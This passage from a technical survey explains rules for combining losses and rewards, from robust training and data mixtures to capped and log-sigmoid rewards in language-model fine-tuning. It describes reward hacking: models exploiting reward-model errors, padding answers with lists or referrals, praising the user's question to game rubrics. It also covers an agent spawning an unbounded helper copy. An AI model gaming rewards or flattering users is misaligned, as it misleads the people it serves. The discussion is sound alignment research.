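Each f is the loss on one training example or group of examples. When t is positive, this is mellowmax with temperature 1/t. As t becomes strongly negative, it approaches the smallest loss.

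Each example's weight in training is proportional to exp(tf), where f is its loss. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. The fourth gets 95 per cent of the weight at t = 1, 25 per cent under the plain average (t = 0) and 0.6 per cent at t = −1. Setting t = 1 is sensible if the fourth example is a rare but real case, while t = −1 is sensible if someone labelled it wrongly.

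Li and colleagues tested positive values of t on fairness problems. In one experiment, they compressed credit data into fewer dimensions and compared the error for people with more and less education. The gap between the two groups' losses narrowed at t = 10 and almost closed at t = 200. The researchers measured each group's loss relative to the best compression possible for that group alone, so a group with inherently complicated data didn't get extra weight for that reason.

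For the test with mislabelled data, they replaced some labels in a standard set of small photographs with random ones, set t to −2, and measured accuracy on test images with unaltered labels.

| Share of training labels corrupted | Ordinary average | Tilted, t = −2 | Corrupted examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 28.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |

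The tilt can also apply across the annotators who label the data. In a simulation with 100 annotators, 80 of whom labelled at random, a negative tilt between annotators did as well as removing those 80 by hand. Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones. When most of the data contained large errors with a consistent pattern, the tilted model could learn the pattern.

No single value of t can serve both purposes, because a rare case and a wrong label with the same loss get the same weight. For data with both problems, Li and colleagues therefore combined a negative tilt among the examples within each class with a positive tilt between classes. They tested this on an HIV dataset with one rare example for every 20 common ones, after reshuffling 30 per cent of the labels. Ordinary training classified 24 per cent of the rare class correctly, four existing methods classified between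 5 and 57 per cent correctly, and the combined tilts classified 78 per cent correctly.

This works when the errors are scattered inside the groups. If one whole group is noisy, the positive tilt between groups raises its weight again.

### Worst-group training and noise

The usual way to train for the worst group is *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. After each update, it multiplies every group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (*CTC-DRO*, 2025) point out that a group whose loss stays highest will eventually receive all the weight.

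This happens because the factors accumulate. After s updates from equal weights, each group has the weight that log-sum-exp would give it if applied to the groups' average losses so far at a temperature of 1/(ηs). The temperature falls as training goes on, so the rule moves towards worst-first. If two groups' losses stay at 3 and 2.5 and η is 0.01, the first group has 148 times the weight of the second after 1,000 updates, even though the extra weight has not lowered its loss.

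*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of the harm. A model must predict numbers from two sources with one constant, and the loss is the squared error. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction for it has a loss of 0.25. The model can choose only 0.3 or 0.6.

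| Prediction | Loss on first source | Loss on second source | Largest loss | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how far each loss exceeds the lower of the two predictions' losses for that source. Predicting 0.6 gives a smaller maximum loss than predicting 0.3, because its loss is 0.03 lower on the noisy source, but its loss is 0.21 higher on the other source. Predicting 0.3 therefore gives the smaller maximum excess.

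Neural networks show the same fault. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, trained a model to read two digits in one image and randomized some of the labels for one digit. Group DRO quickly moved most of the weight, and in extreme cases all of it, to the noisy digit, and accuracy on the clean one fell.

Their remedy estimates how far each task is from its best loss, using only the slope and curvature of the loss. Suppose a loss is c + ½hx², where x is the distance from the best setting and c is the part that training cannot remove. The slope g is hx and the curvature is h, so g²/(2h) equals ½hx², which does not include c. With weights based on this estimate, accuracy on the clean digit stayed level as the noise increased. In a second test, with four image-classification tasks and completely random labels in one of them, the other adaptive methods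 failed completely and this one was affected least.

### Subtracting an attainable baseline

The idea of subtracting the floor appeared earlier in language modelling. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues wanted a model that predicts restaurant reviews well even when most of its training text is news. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding nine times as much news to the training text raised it to 43.

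The researchers sorted sentences into ten topics and concentrated training on the topics with the highest losses. With ordinary losses this backfired because training focused almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews and so has a higher loss even for a good model. They then subtracted an estimate of each topic's *entropy*, the loss that even the best possible model would have. With this baseline, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with standard training on the same mixture.

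They estimated the entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. This crude model overestimates the entropy, but an error that is the same for every topic cancels when the rule compares topics. They also had to group the sentences by topic, because without topics the worst cases were garbled sentences and perplexity rose above 80.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied the idea to the mixture of text that a language model learns from. Their method has three steps:

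1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using its *excess loss*, the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's, and record the average weight of each domain.
3. Train the large model on a mixture with those weights as its proportions.

A surplus cap at the baseline sets any negative excess to zero for each token (a word or part of one), so doing better than the reference on one token can't offset doing worse on another.

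Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for one with 8 billion. On the Pile, which has 22 domains, the share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent, while the share of scientific papers from one large archive fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. The large model still improved on every domain, including those with less text. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the ordinary model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Choosing the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

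An ablation with 280-million-parameter models separated the two parts of the excess loss. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| How the domain weights were chosen | Average domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 |
| Excess over the reference | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| Highest loss, no baseline | 2.62 | 2.66 |
| Lowest reference loss | 4.18 | 4.27 |

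Giving more weight to the domain with the highest loss made even the highest loss worse. Weight given to a domain that can't improve is taken from the others, and in language modelling, training on one domain also improves performance on others.

### What the choice of zero does

A designer can measure a deficit from an ideal value or from the best attainable value. With a plain average, this choice doesn't affect training, because the baseline is a constant. It matters only for rules that give larger deficits more weight. Suppose a noisy group has a loss of 3 and can reach 2.9, while a neglected group has a loss of 1.5 and can reach 0.5. The table shows the neglected group's share of the training weight.

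| Rule | Measured from zero | Measured from the attainable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 33% | 91% |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 11% | 99.9% |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 0.5 | 5% | 86% |
| Largest deficit | 0% | 100% |

The same change would help the cold agent in the worked example. If the draughty shelter is the best it can do, its attainable warmth deficit is 7.9, and it is only 0.1 above that. It would then eat instead of pursuing the shelter, even under the worst-first rule, and it would not become indifferent when the shelter was gone. Unlike a deficit cap, a correct baseline does this without hiding any improvement the agent could make.

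### Weighting in 2025 and 2026

Sometimes nobody can estimate the attainable loss. Bartelds and colleagues met this problem in multilingual speech recognition. Their loss grows with the length of a recording, so group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had long recordings, even though Spanish was among the languages the model recognized best. Dividing the loss by length didn't solve the problem, and they knew of no reliable way to estimate how hard each language is.

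They instead changed the weight update to divide each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant α, so a group that already has a large weight gains more slowly. The weights then tend towards values at which weight plus α is proportional to loss. With α near zero, the weights are proportional to the losses, as they are for a power mean with p = 2. A group whose loss cannot be reduced still gets weight, but it can no longer end up with all of it.

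Bartelds and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model, languages and amount of data. Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 and the worst language's error in 7. Their method, which also matched the length of recordings in each batch, lowered the worst language's error in every case. The largest gain was for Cantonese, where the character error rate fell from 97.2 to 51.4 per cent. In an ablation on another set of languages, the worst error was 71.5 per cent with the full method, 194.2 without the smoothing and 114.8 with ordinary training. (Extra characters can push the rate above 100.)

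*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) softens group DRO differently, by penalizing weights that stray from a reference distribution. If the reference is equal weights and the penalty is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the worst case becomes exactly the tilted score with t = 1/T. The paper's result is mainly theoretical, but it includes a preliminary test on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

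Researchers have looked for ways to choose text mixtures that take less computation than DoReMi or are more stable. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy losses make DoReMi's weights oscillate, so it may have to process much of the training text before they settle. *DomainPilot* (2026) says DoReMi takes three times as much computation as ordinary training, but that can be true only if all three of its models are the same size. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes two alternatives. One trains models on many trial mixtures and fits a regression to predict the best mixture. The other gives more data to domains whose losses are falling slowly. This second method can also keep favoring a domain whose loss cannot fall further, unless it compares the loss with a realistic target.

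DoReMi turns the weights on losses into amounts of text. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) treats these as separate choices. Its experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two mixtures of two kinds of text, changing only the weights on their losses within each mixture. In each mixture, doubling the weight on one kind improved scores on both general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. A designer can therefore give a domain more urgency without showing the model more text from it.

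### A baseline that excuses too much

An attainable baseline has to be estimated, and a poor estimate can hide a deficit that the model could have reduced. Suppose a domain has a loss of 3 and could reach 2, but a weak reference model reached only 2.9. The domain's estimated excess is 0.1 instead of 1, so it gets little weight, because the loss that the reference model failed to remove is counted as irreducible.

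DoReMi's own results show that this happens. On a second collection of text, Xie and colleagues began with a reference model trained on equal shares of each domain, and the method gave conversations 10 per cent of the mixture. When they trained a new reference model on that mixture and ran the method again, the share rose to 22 per cent, close to the 27 per cent that other researchers had found by tuning the mixture on the final tasks. The model trained on the first mixture was about as accurate as one trained on equal shares, and the model trained on the second matched the accuracy of one trained on the tuned mixture. On the Pile, increasing the size of the small models from 280 million to 1 billion parameters reduced the share of general web text from 61 per cent to 12, and the large model's gain in accuracy from 6.5 points to 2.3.

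The other ways of estimating a floor can also be wrong. A bigram model is likely to overestimate the floor most for text that depends on long-range structure, and so to treat learnable loss on that text as irreducible. The estimate by He and colleagues relies on the slope of the loss, which is small near the floor but also when training is stuck on a plateau. *ToReMi* (2025), which lowers the weight of noisy topics in a language model's training text, found faster learning overall but worse results on some reasoning tasks, possibly because the method also removed difficult examples from which the model could have learned.

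A baseline can also be too low. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models whose losses on two sources are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and, for example, (0.51, 0.4). Subtracting the lowest loss on each source, 0 and 0.4, leaves excesses of (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0). Minimizing the largest excess selects the second model, although the third is far better on the second source and only 0.01 worse on the first. The baseline of 0 comes from the first model, which is useless on the second source and may simply have memorized the first. The hard maximum is partly responsible for the poor choice, since log-sum-exp at temperature 0.1 gives the second model 0.569 and the third 0.511, and so selects the third.

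The temperature also determines how accurate the baselines have to be. An error of 0.3 in one group's baseline changes its weight relative to the others by a factor of 1.8 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.1. A higher temperature is therefore better when the baselines are uncertain. Leaving the baselines out doesn't avoid the problem, because with log-sum-exp this is the same as assuming every group has the same floor, which is usually a worse estimate.

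A minimum weight gives some protection against neglecting a group that could still improve. Oren and colleagues kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its ordinary weight, mainly to stabilize training. DoReMi's minimum is about 0.005 per cent for each of the 22 domains, which is too little to reveal that a domain could improve. If a group has a high loss and almost no excess, training a model on that group alone is a more direct check. If that model's loss falls well below the baseline, the group needs more weight.

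## Caps and diminishing returns in language models

After a language model has learned from a mixture of text, engineers usually train it further with rewards. The model writes responses to a prompt, a *reward model* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model has learned to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Engineers often want responses to be helpful, harmless and accurate, so they need a rule for combining several scores.

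High scores can cause as much trouble as low ones in language models, because a reward model only approximates human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strong optimization can lead a language model to systematically exploit small errors in the reward model. Past some point, a higher score no longer means a better response. Some of the remedies in the survey bound or reshape the reward, as a surplus cap does.

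### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smooth surplus cap from probabilities. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models. It assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring response 1 to response 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

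Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. They want training to multiply the probability of each response by its chance of being good. Standard training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength 1, the best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score). The score therefore has to be the logarithm of the chance of being good:

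score = ln σ(r − reference reward)

With several criteria, the total is the sum of these scores. Each score is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good on one criterion. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on all of them. The sum also ranks responses exactly as the geometric mean of the chances does. The geometric mean is the power mean at p = 0, which El Mabsout and colleagues used as an "and" for robots.

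Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum ranks the first higher because its chance of being good on both criteria is 81 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the second.

The transform also reduces the incentive to improve a response that is already good. If one response has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 per cent chance, training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, compared with only 1.01 for the transformed reward.

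### A bounded weight for a hopeless criterion

A criterion's weight in training is the slope of the transform, 1 − σ(r − reference). The table lists this weight beside the one from MORE, the exponential rule for simulated agents, with zero at the reference.

| Reward relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | MORE |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 22,026 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 148 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

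Above the reference, the weights under the two rules shrink in nearly the same way. Below it, the log-sigmoid weight levels off at 1, so a criterion that the model can't improve never counts more than twice as much as one at its reference. SFELLA has the opposite shape, with an exponential for shortfalls and a slower curve for surpluses.

The drawback is that the rule hardly distinguishes a bad shortfall from a terrible one. If the agent from the worked example used it, with each setpoint as the reference, deficits of (8, 4, 2) would give a total penalty of 14.1 and deficits of (10, 1, 1) a penalty of 12.6. As with the plain sum, the agent would mistake a change from the first set of deficits to the second for progress, and it would eat instead of walking to the draughty shelter.

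This is reasonable if the goal is for a response to pass every criterion, since missing one is a failure no matter how large the miss. It is less reasonable for a body, where the size of a shortfall determines the damage.

Wang and colleagues apply the transform to each response before averaging over responses, whereas MORE agents average first. A model whose rewards are equally likely to be 3 above or 3 below the reference scores 0.86 less than one whose rewards always match the reference. The rule therefore penalizes inconsistent quality on a single criterion as well as imbalance between criteria.

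### Choosing the reference and testing the rule

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the model's predictions the same but changes the result of applying a curved function to them. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a reference for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of the reply "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the reward that 85 per cent of the starting model's responses fall below.

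If the reference is too low, the transformed reward levels off while the responses are still poor. If it is too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve and the transform has no effect. Using a reference of zero for all prompts gave worse results than using the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount.

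For the main tests, the researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged the results with a larger reward model not used in training, and by asking another version of PaLM 2 which responses were better. On each criterion separately, the transformed reward beat the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. Training with the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones.

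It also reduced two known shortcuts. Models trained on the raw reward tended to answer in lists when the aim was helpfulness, and to tell users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional when the aim was harmlessness. Both habits raised the reward without necessarily improving the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on both criteria together by comparing the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum produced wins more often, even when the model had moved only a short way from its starting point. A model at that stage has had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards, so the researchers credit this part of the gain to better balance between the criteria. The gap widened as the models moved further, because the raw-reward models had begun to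 exploit those errors.

They also tested the rule without any training, by sampling up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined score. The transformed sum did better here too, so its advantage doesn't depend on the details of the training algorithm. The tests used only two criteria, so they provide little evidence about how the rule works when one of many criteria can't be met.

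### Stopping each reward at a threshold

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) puts the cap in the training procedure instead of the formula. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply resembled a human's wording, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged overall quality with a separate score that averaged measures of wording and variety.

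As either reward rose, quality first improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues call this turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. A designer who sets each cap in isolation can therefore set both wrongly.

Their best methods kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. A reward's weight grew while the reward was below its proxy point and shrank once it was above. One version treated the proxy points only as minimums, and the intent reward drifted past its proxy point. The other required each reward to match its proxy point, so a reward above it could get a negative weight. This second version did slightly better by the end of training.

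Both versions gave better quality than a fixed weighted sum. They also beat a reward that subtracted the squared distance from each threshold with fixed weights, even though it had the same targets. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from adjusting the weights during training. A method that maximized the weighted sum under the constraint that no reward exceed its threshold did less well, probably because training was unstable.

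An unreachable threshold is a danger for this kind of method because the weight on an unmet requirement keeps growing, much as it does in group DRO. Moskovitz and colleagues capped each reward's weight at 1, mainly to stabilize training. With two rewards, the weight on staying close to the starting model is 2 minus the sum of the reward weights. A reward with an unreachable threshold can therefore take at most half of the total weight, and the other reward still counts. If both thresholds are unreachable, the weight on staying close to the starting model falls to zero.

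The experiments showed the same effect. When the researchers raised the thresholds by 10 per cent, the penalty for moving away no longer affected training, which pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent too low sped up early progress but lowered the final quality.

Finding the thresholds required repeated measurements of true quality, at first over ten training runs. The researchers also developed a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run, which saved computation but sometimes missed the best pair. The theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the models produced during training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap for training with a minimum threshold on each constrained objective.

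### Rubrics, saturation and vetoes

Many newer systems score responses with a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that another language model marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. Each criterion has a weight and a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores divided by the total of the positive weights, kept between 0 and 1.

This sum lets a response make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a critical criterion has a weight of 5 and five minor ones have a weight of 1 each. A response that meets only the critical criterion scores 0.5, the same as one that meets only the five minor ones. One alternative in the paper treats several criteria as a single item that earns credit only if all of them hold. When each score is 0 or 1, the minimum and every power mean with p at or below 0 would give the group this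 same result, so within that range the value of p matters only for graded scores.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, list several further departures from the weighted sum:

- A veto cancels the whole reward if a response fails a critical criterion.
- Saturation gives diminishing credit for excelling on one criterion past a threshold.
- Interaction terms let the value of one criterion depend on another.
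- Reward shaping enlarges the differences between high scores, so that training can tell good responses apart.

Saturation and shaping counteract each other when a designer applies both to the same criterion, because saturation shrinks differences at the top of the range and shaping enlarges them.

Early in training, the model learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for patterns in responses with suspiciously high rewards, then used the veto to give a score of zero to any response that opened by praising the user's question or that praised itself. Training became more stable and could run for longer.

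Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.29 to 70.50, though one instruction-following score fell by 1.85 points. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 68.08. The baseline is the model before this training, so the gain combines the effects of the rubrics, the choice of examples and the aggregation rule.

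They also found a conflict between skills that no cap removes. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and a model trained only on instruction-following lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They addressed this by training in stages, starting with instruction-following. An aggregation rule can set the compromise between two conflicting skills, but training in stages may make a better one possible.

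Vetoes are still common in 2026. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the score on each constraint against reward hacking, so a single violation makes the reward zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to describe images faithfully. It gives partial credit for ordinary criteria but cancels that credit when a response falls into a listed pitfall.

With a veto, the objective can again get stuck at zero. If every response to a prompt violates the constraint, they all score zero, and a better answer earns no more than a worse one. Under the weighted sum, a criterion that every response fails subtracts the same amount from each, so a better answer still scores higher. GRPO, the training method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, compares the responses to a prompt with one another, which makes this difference especially clear.

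Designers can look for hopeless criteria before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instructs the model that writes a rubric to check that a known good answer satisfies every essential item. Any item the answer fails is wrong or unnecessary. This check catches impossible requirements, but not ones that are possible in principle but too hard for the model being trained.

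*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second case by giving more training weight to criteria that the current model can learn from, while keeping the human-chosen weights for evaluation. Unlike a deficit cap, this allows a criterion to have little influence on training for a while without becoming less important in the final assessment.

### Pihlakas's case for concave goals

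The caps described so far protect training against unreliable rewards, but Roland Pihlakas, who co-developed SFELLA, argues that AI agents should have diminishing returns in their goals even when the measurements are perfect. He distinguishes bounded needs from unbounded goals. Bounded needs, such as temperature or social contact, have a target range, and too much harms the need itself. Unbounded goals, such as money, have no upper limit, but each extra unit should be worth less than the one before. He suggests that they differ because an agent can stockpile money but has to keep meeting most bodily needs.

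For the bounded needs, Pihlakas proposes a sum of squared deviations:

reward = −w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² − … − wₙ(targetₙ − actualₙ)²

For the rest, Pihlakas favours a curve such as a logarithm. Both functions are concave (they bend downwards), so moderate results on all goals score better than extreme results on a few. An agent with this reward has little reason to act once it has reached all its targets. Pihlakas expects such agents to be easier to interrupt and less likely to seize resources than agents that always pursue more.

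One objection is that an agent with bounded goals could still build a helper that works without limit. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and dislikes effort, might launch a tireless copy of itself to guard the bin, since the copy would slightly raise the chance of keeping the 100 and would do the work. Pihlakas replies that launching the helper has drawbacks for the agent, which remains responsible for what the helper does and has other goals that the helper could damage. He regards bounded goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety. His reply works only if the agent's other goals cover the harm that the helper might do.

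With squared deviations, a need can't score better than zero, but its penalty has no limit. Pihlakas notes that needs will therefore often dominate goals with logarithmic rewards. With equal weights, a deviation of 3 subtracts 9 points. If the reward for x units of money is ln(x + 1), the agent would need about 8,100 units to make up for it. He accepts this to a degree, since he thinks of needs as similar to constraints, but he doesn't want a strict ranking.

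The money goal can also outweigh the needs. If it has an exponential penalty for debt, as in SFELLA, a debt of 5 subtracts 147 points, while a deviation of 5 in a need subtracts 25. Pihlakas warns that a careless choice of this penalty could let money override the needs and bring back runaway behaviour.

### A target set too high

Pihlakas also warns that a wrongly set target can harm goals whose targets are right, because the agent may sacrifice those goals while pursuing something it can't achieve. Suppose an agent needs 10 units each of food and warmth, and has 20 units of effort, each of which supplies one unit of either. With both targets at 10, it meets both needs exactly.

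If someone sets the warmth target to 50 by mistake, an agent that minimizes squared deviations puts all 20 units into warmth. It gets no food and is still 30 units short of the mistaken target. Any power mean of the deficits with p above 1 gives the same result, because warmth has the larger deficit however the agent divides its effort. Under squared deviations, the designer would have to weight food more than three times as heavily as warmth before the agent put any units into food.

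With the log-sigmoid transform and the targets as references, the agent also puts all its effort into warmth, but only by a tiny margin. Both needs have a weight close to 1 while they are well short of their targets, so a slight preference for food changes the outcome. If food counts 1.1 times as much as warmth, the agent spends 7.7 units on food. With a deficit cap of 20 on warmth, the agent would spend all 10 units on food, but it would ignore real improvements past the cap, as described in the worked example.

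Pihlakas points out that an adversary might exploit the same weakness deliberately, by pushing one of an agent's variables far out of range to control what the agent does. The adversary gains more influence this way under rules that give more weight to the largest deficit.

### Language models with targets to maintain

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) present safety benchmarks for grid-world agents that must balance several goals and share resources. According to Pihlakas, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms were poorly suited to these tasks.

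In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simpler tasks in text. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten times on each task, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model read the current state and its rewards, then replied with one or two numbers.

| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest without exhausting the stock | Claude took too much, GPT too little |
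| One need | Keep one variable near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent variables near 100 | One variable sometimes rose far past its target |
| Two unlimited goals | Collect both, with diminishing returns | Both models often collected only one |

In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini kept both variables within about 10 of their targets for more than 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second variable, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, the overshoot reached 10,978 while the first variable was only 3 away from its target.

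In the task with two unlimited goals, the amounts in the published runs always added up to 10 per step. Claude began one run with fairly even splits, then moved from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4, 7 and 3, and eventually 10 and 0. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of the failures and their raw data instead of average scores because they wanted to describe the types of failure, not rank the models.

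They offer several possible explanations. The models may copy patterns in their own recent actions, or fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain. Long repetitive tasks may disturb their internal states. Training on weighted sums of rewards may also have taught them to neglect one goal in favour of another. The researchers suggest training on concave rewards as a remedy.

The runs with two needs fit the last explanation poorly. The needs were independent, so the model would have lost nothing by leaving the second variable alone, and an overshoot of 10,978 is bad whether the score uses the sum of deviations, the sum of their squares or the largest deviation. Without a cap on surplus, the overshoot could count as success, but an agent maximizing the variable could have requested a huge amount at once. The model's requests for the second variable instead rose in steps of 5, from 15, 20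 and 25 to 315, 320 and 325, with occasional interruptions, which looks more like continuing a number pattern.

A plain sum is a better candidate in the task with two unlimited goals, but it doesn't predict the collapse by itself. A 5–5 split and a 10–0 split both add 10 to the total, so an equally weighted sum favors neither. If the value of each goal grows logarithmically, the last unit of the neglected goal in Claude's run was worth seven times as much as the last unit of the other.

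In a more recent abstract, *BioBlue* favours the explanation that models copy their own recent actions, but does not explain why this happens only with several goals. With a single need, the same models could wait when waiting was right.

The models received a separate reward for each goal, not a combined score, so the study didn't compare aggregation rules. A direct test would train copies of one model on these tasks with different combined rewards, such as a plain sum and a sum of squared deviations. Half of the runs would hide the record of past actions. If the model drifts because it copies that record, hiding it should prevent the drift under either reward. Squared deviations should reduce the drift even with the record visible if the training reward is the cause.

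## What the cases share, where they differ, and how the parameter is chosen

The rules in all six cases pass each deficit through a curve and add up the results, and some then take a root or a logarithm of the total. The curve gets steeper as a deficit grows, so improving a drive counts for more when its deficit is larger. As in the worked example, a drive that no action can change does not affect how the actions rank, unless its fulfilment is stuck at zero and the rule is a power mean of fulfilments with p at or below 0.

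The table's "pull" column shows how much more a unit of relief counts when a deficit is twice as large, or when a fulfilment or income is half as large.

| Case | What counts as a deficit | Rule and parameter | Pull | A need that nobody can meet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Deviation from a setpoint | Sum of n-th powers, then root m | 8 times at n = 4 | Weakens the reward for meeting other needs if m is above 1 | Rat experiments support the direction of the effects, not the exponents |
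| Simulated agents | Shortfall in a running total | Exponentials, temperature 1 | 7.4 times for 4 against 2, 55 times for 8 against 4 | Drops out if it never responds, can dominate if it responds slightly | Small grid worlds |
| Robots | Low long-run fulfilment | Power mean, p = 0 or −1 | 2 times at p = 0, 4 times at p = −1 | Hides all other objectives if it stays at zero | Simulated benchmark tasks |
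| Public policy | Low income, or distance to a shop | Atkinson (ε) or Kolm–Pollak (k) | 2 times at ε = 1; 7.4 times for 20 km against 10 km at k = 0.2 | Drops out of the choice | Axioms, surveys and site plans for US cities |
| Model training | Loss above an ideal or attainable level | Log-sum-exp, temperature μ | 2.7 times for 0.2 against 0.1 at μ = 0.1 | Takes weight from other tasks unless the designer subtracts a baseline | Trained neural networks |
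| Language-model rewards | Reward below a reference | Log-sigmoid, no exponent | 1.2 times for 2 against 1 | Keeps a limited weight | Training with two criteria |

### Differences that change behaviour

Since dᵖ = exp(p · ln d), a power mean of deficits gives the same ranking as log-sum-exp at temperature 1/p applied to their logarithms. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a change from 4 to 8 should count as much as a change from 1 to 2 (equal ratios) or from 1 to 5 (equal differences).

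The choice between log-sum-exp and a power mean matters most when all the deficits grow in proportion, because log-sum-exp then moves closer to worst-first while a power mean's priorities stay the same. At temperature 1, log-sum-exp gives an exchange rate of 1.5 for deficits of 0.8 and 0.4, and about 10¹⁷ for deficits of 80 and 40.

The cases also apply their rules at different points in time. El Mabsout and colleagues combine long-run values rather than each step's rewards. These values count only future rewards, while a running total also includes what each need has already received. A body needs something like a running total, because a meal is worth more after a fast.

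Keramati and Gutkin's reward is given at every step, but it belongs with the cases that use running totals. Each reward is the fall in overall need at that step, so without discounting the rewards add up to the total fall. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* starts with the goal of keeping overall need low after all gains and losses are counted. It arrives at the same reward as the one that lets an ordinary learning algorithm solve the problem.

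When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can average before or after it applies the rule. Suppose a gamble leaves deficits of (8, 0) or (0, 8) with equal chances, and a safe plan always leaves (5, 5). The rule sums fourth powers, and lower scores are better. Averaging first turns the gamble into (4, 4), which scores 512 and beats the safe plan's 1,250. Applying the rule first gives the gamble 4,096, so the safe plan wins. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging first when a policy will run many times and its rewards accumulate, and applying the rule first when a single run matters most. An agent that could starve on one bad day should therefore apply the rule first.

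Surplus caps, deficit caps and baselines all change the deficits before the rule combines them. Measuring from an attainable level removes the influence of a need the agent cannot meet, but it can discourage improvements if the baseline moves. Suppose the cold agent can repair its draughty shelter, which would lower the attainable warmth deficit from 7.9 to 2. At a warmth deficit of 8, its measured deficit would jump from 0.1 to 6 after the repair, giving it a reason to leave the shelter broken. The agent avoids this only if it scores the situations before and after the repair against the same baseline.

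### No parameter fixes the scales

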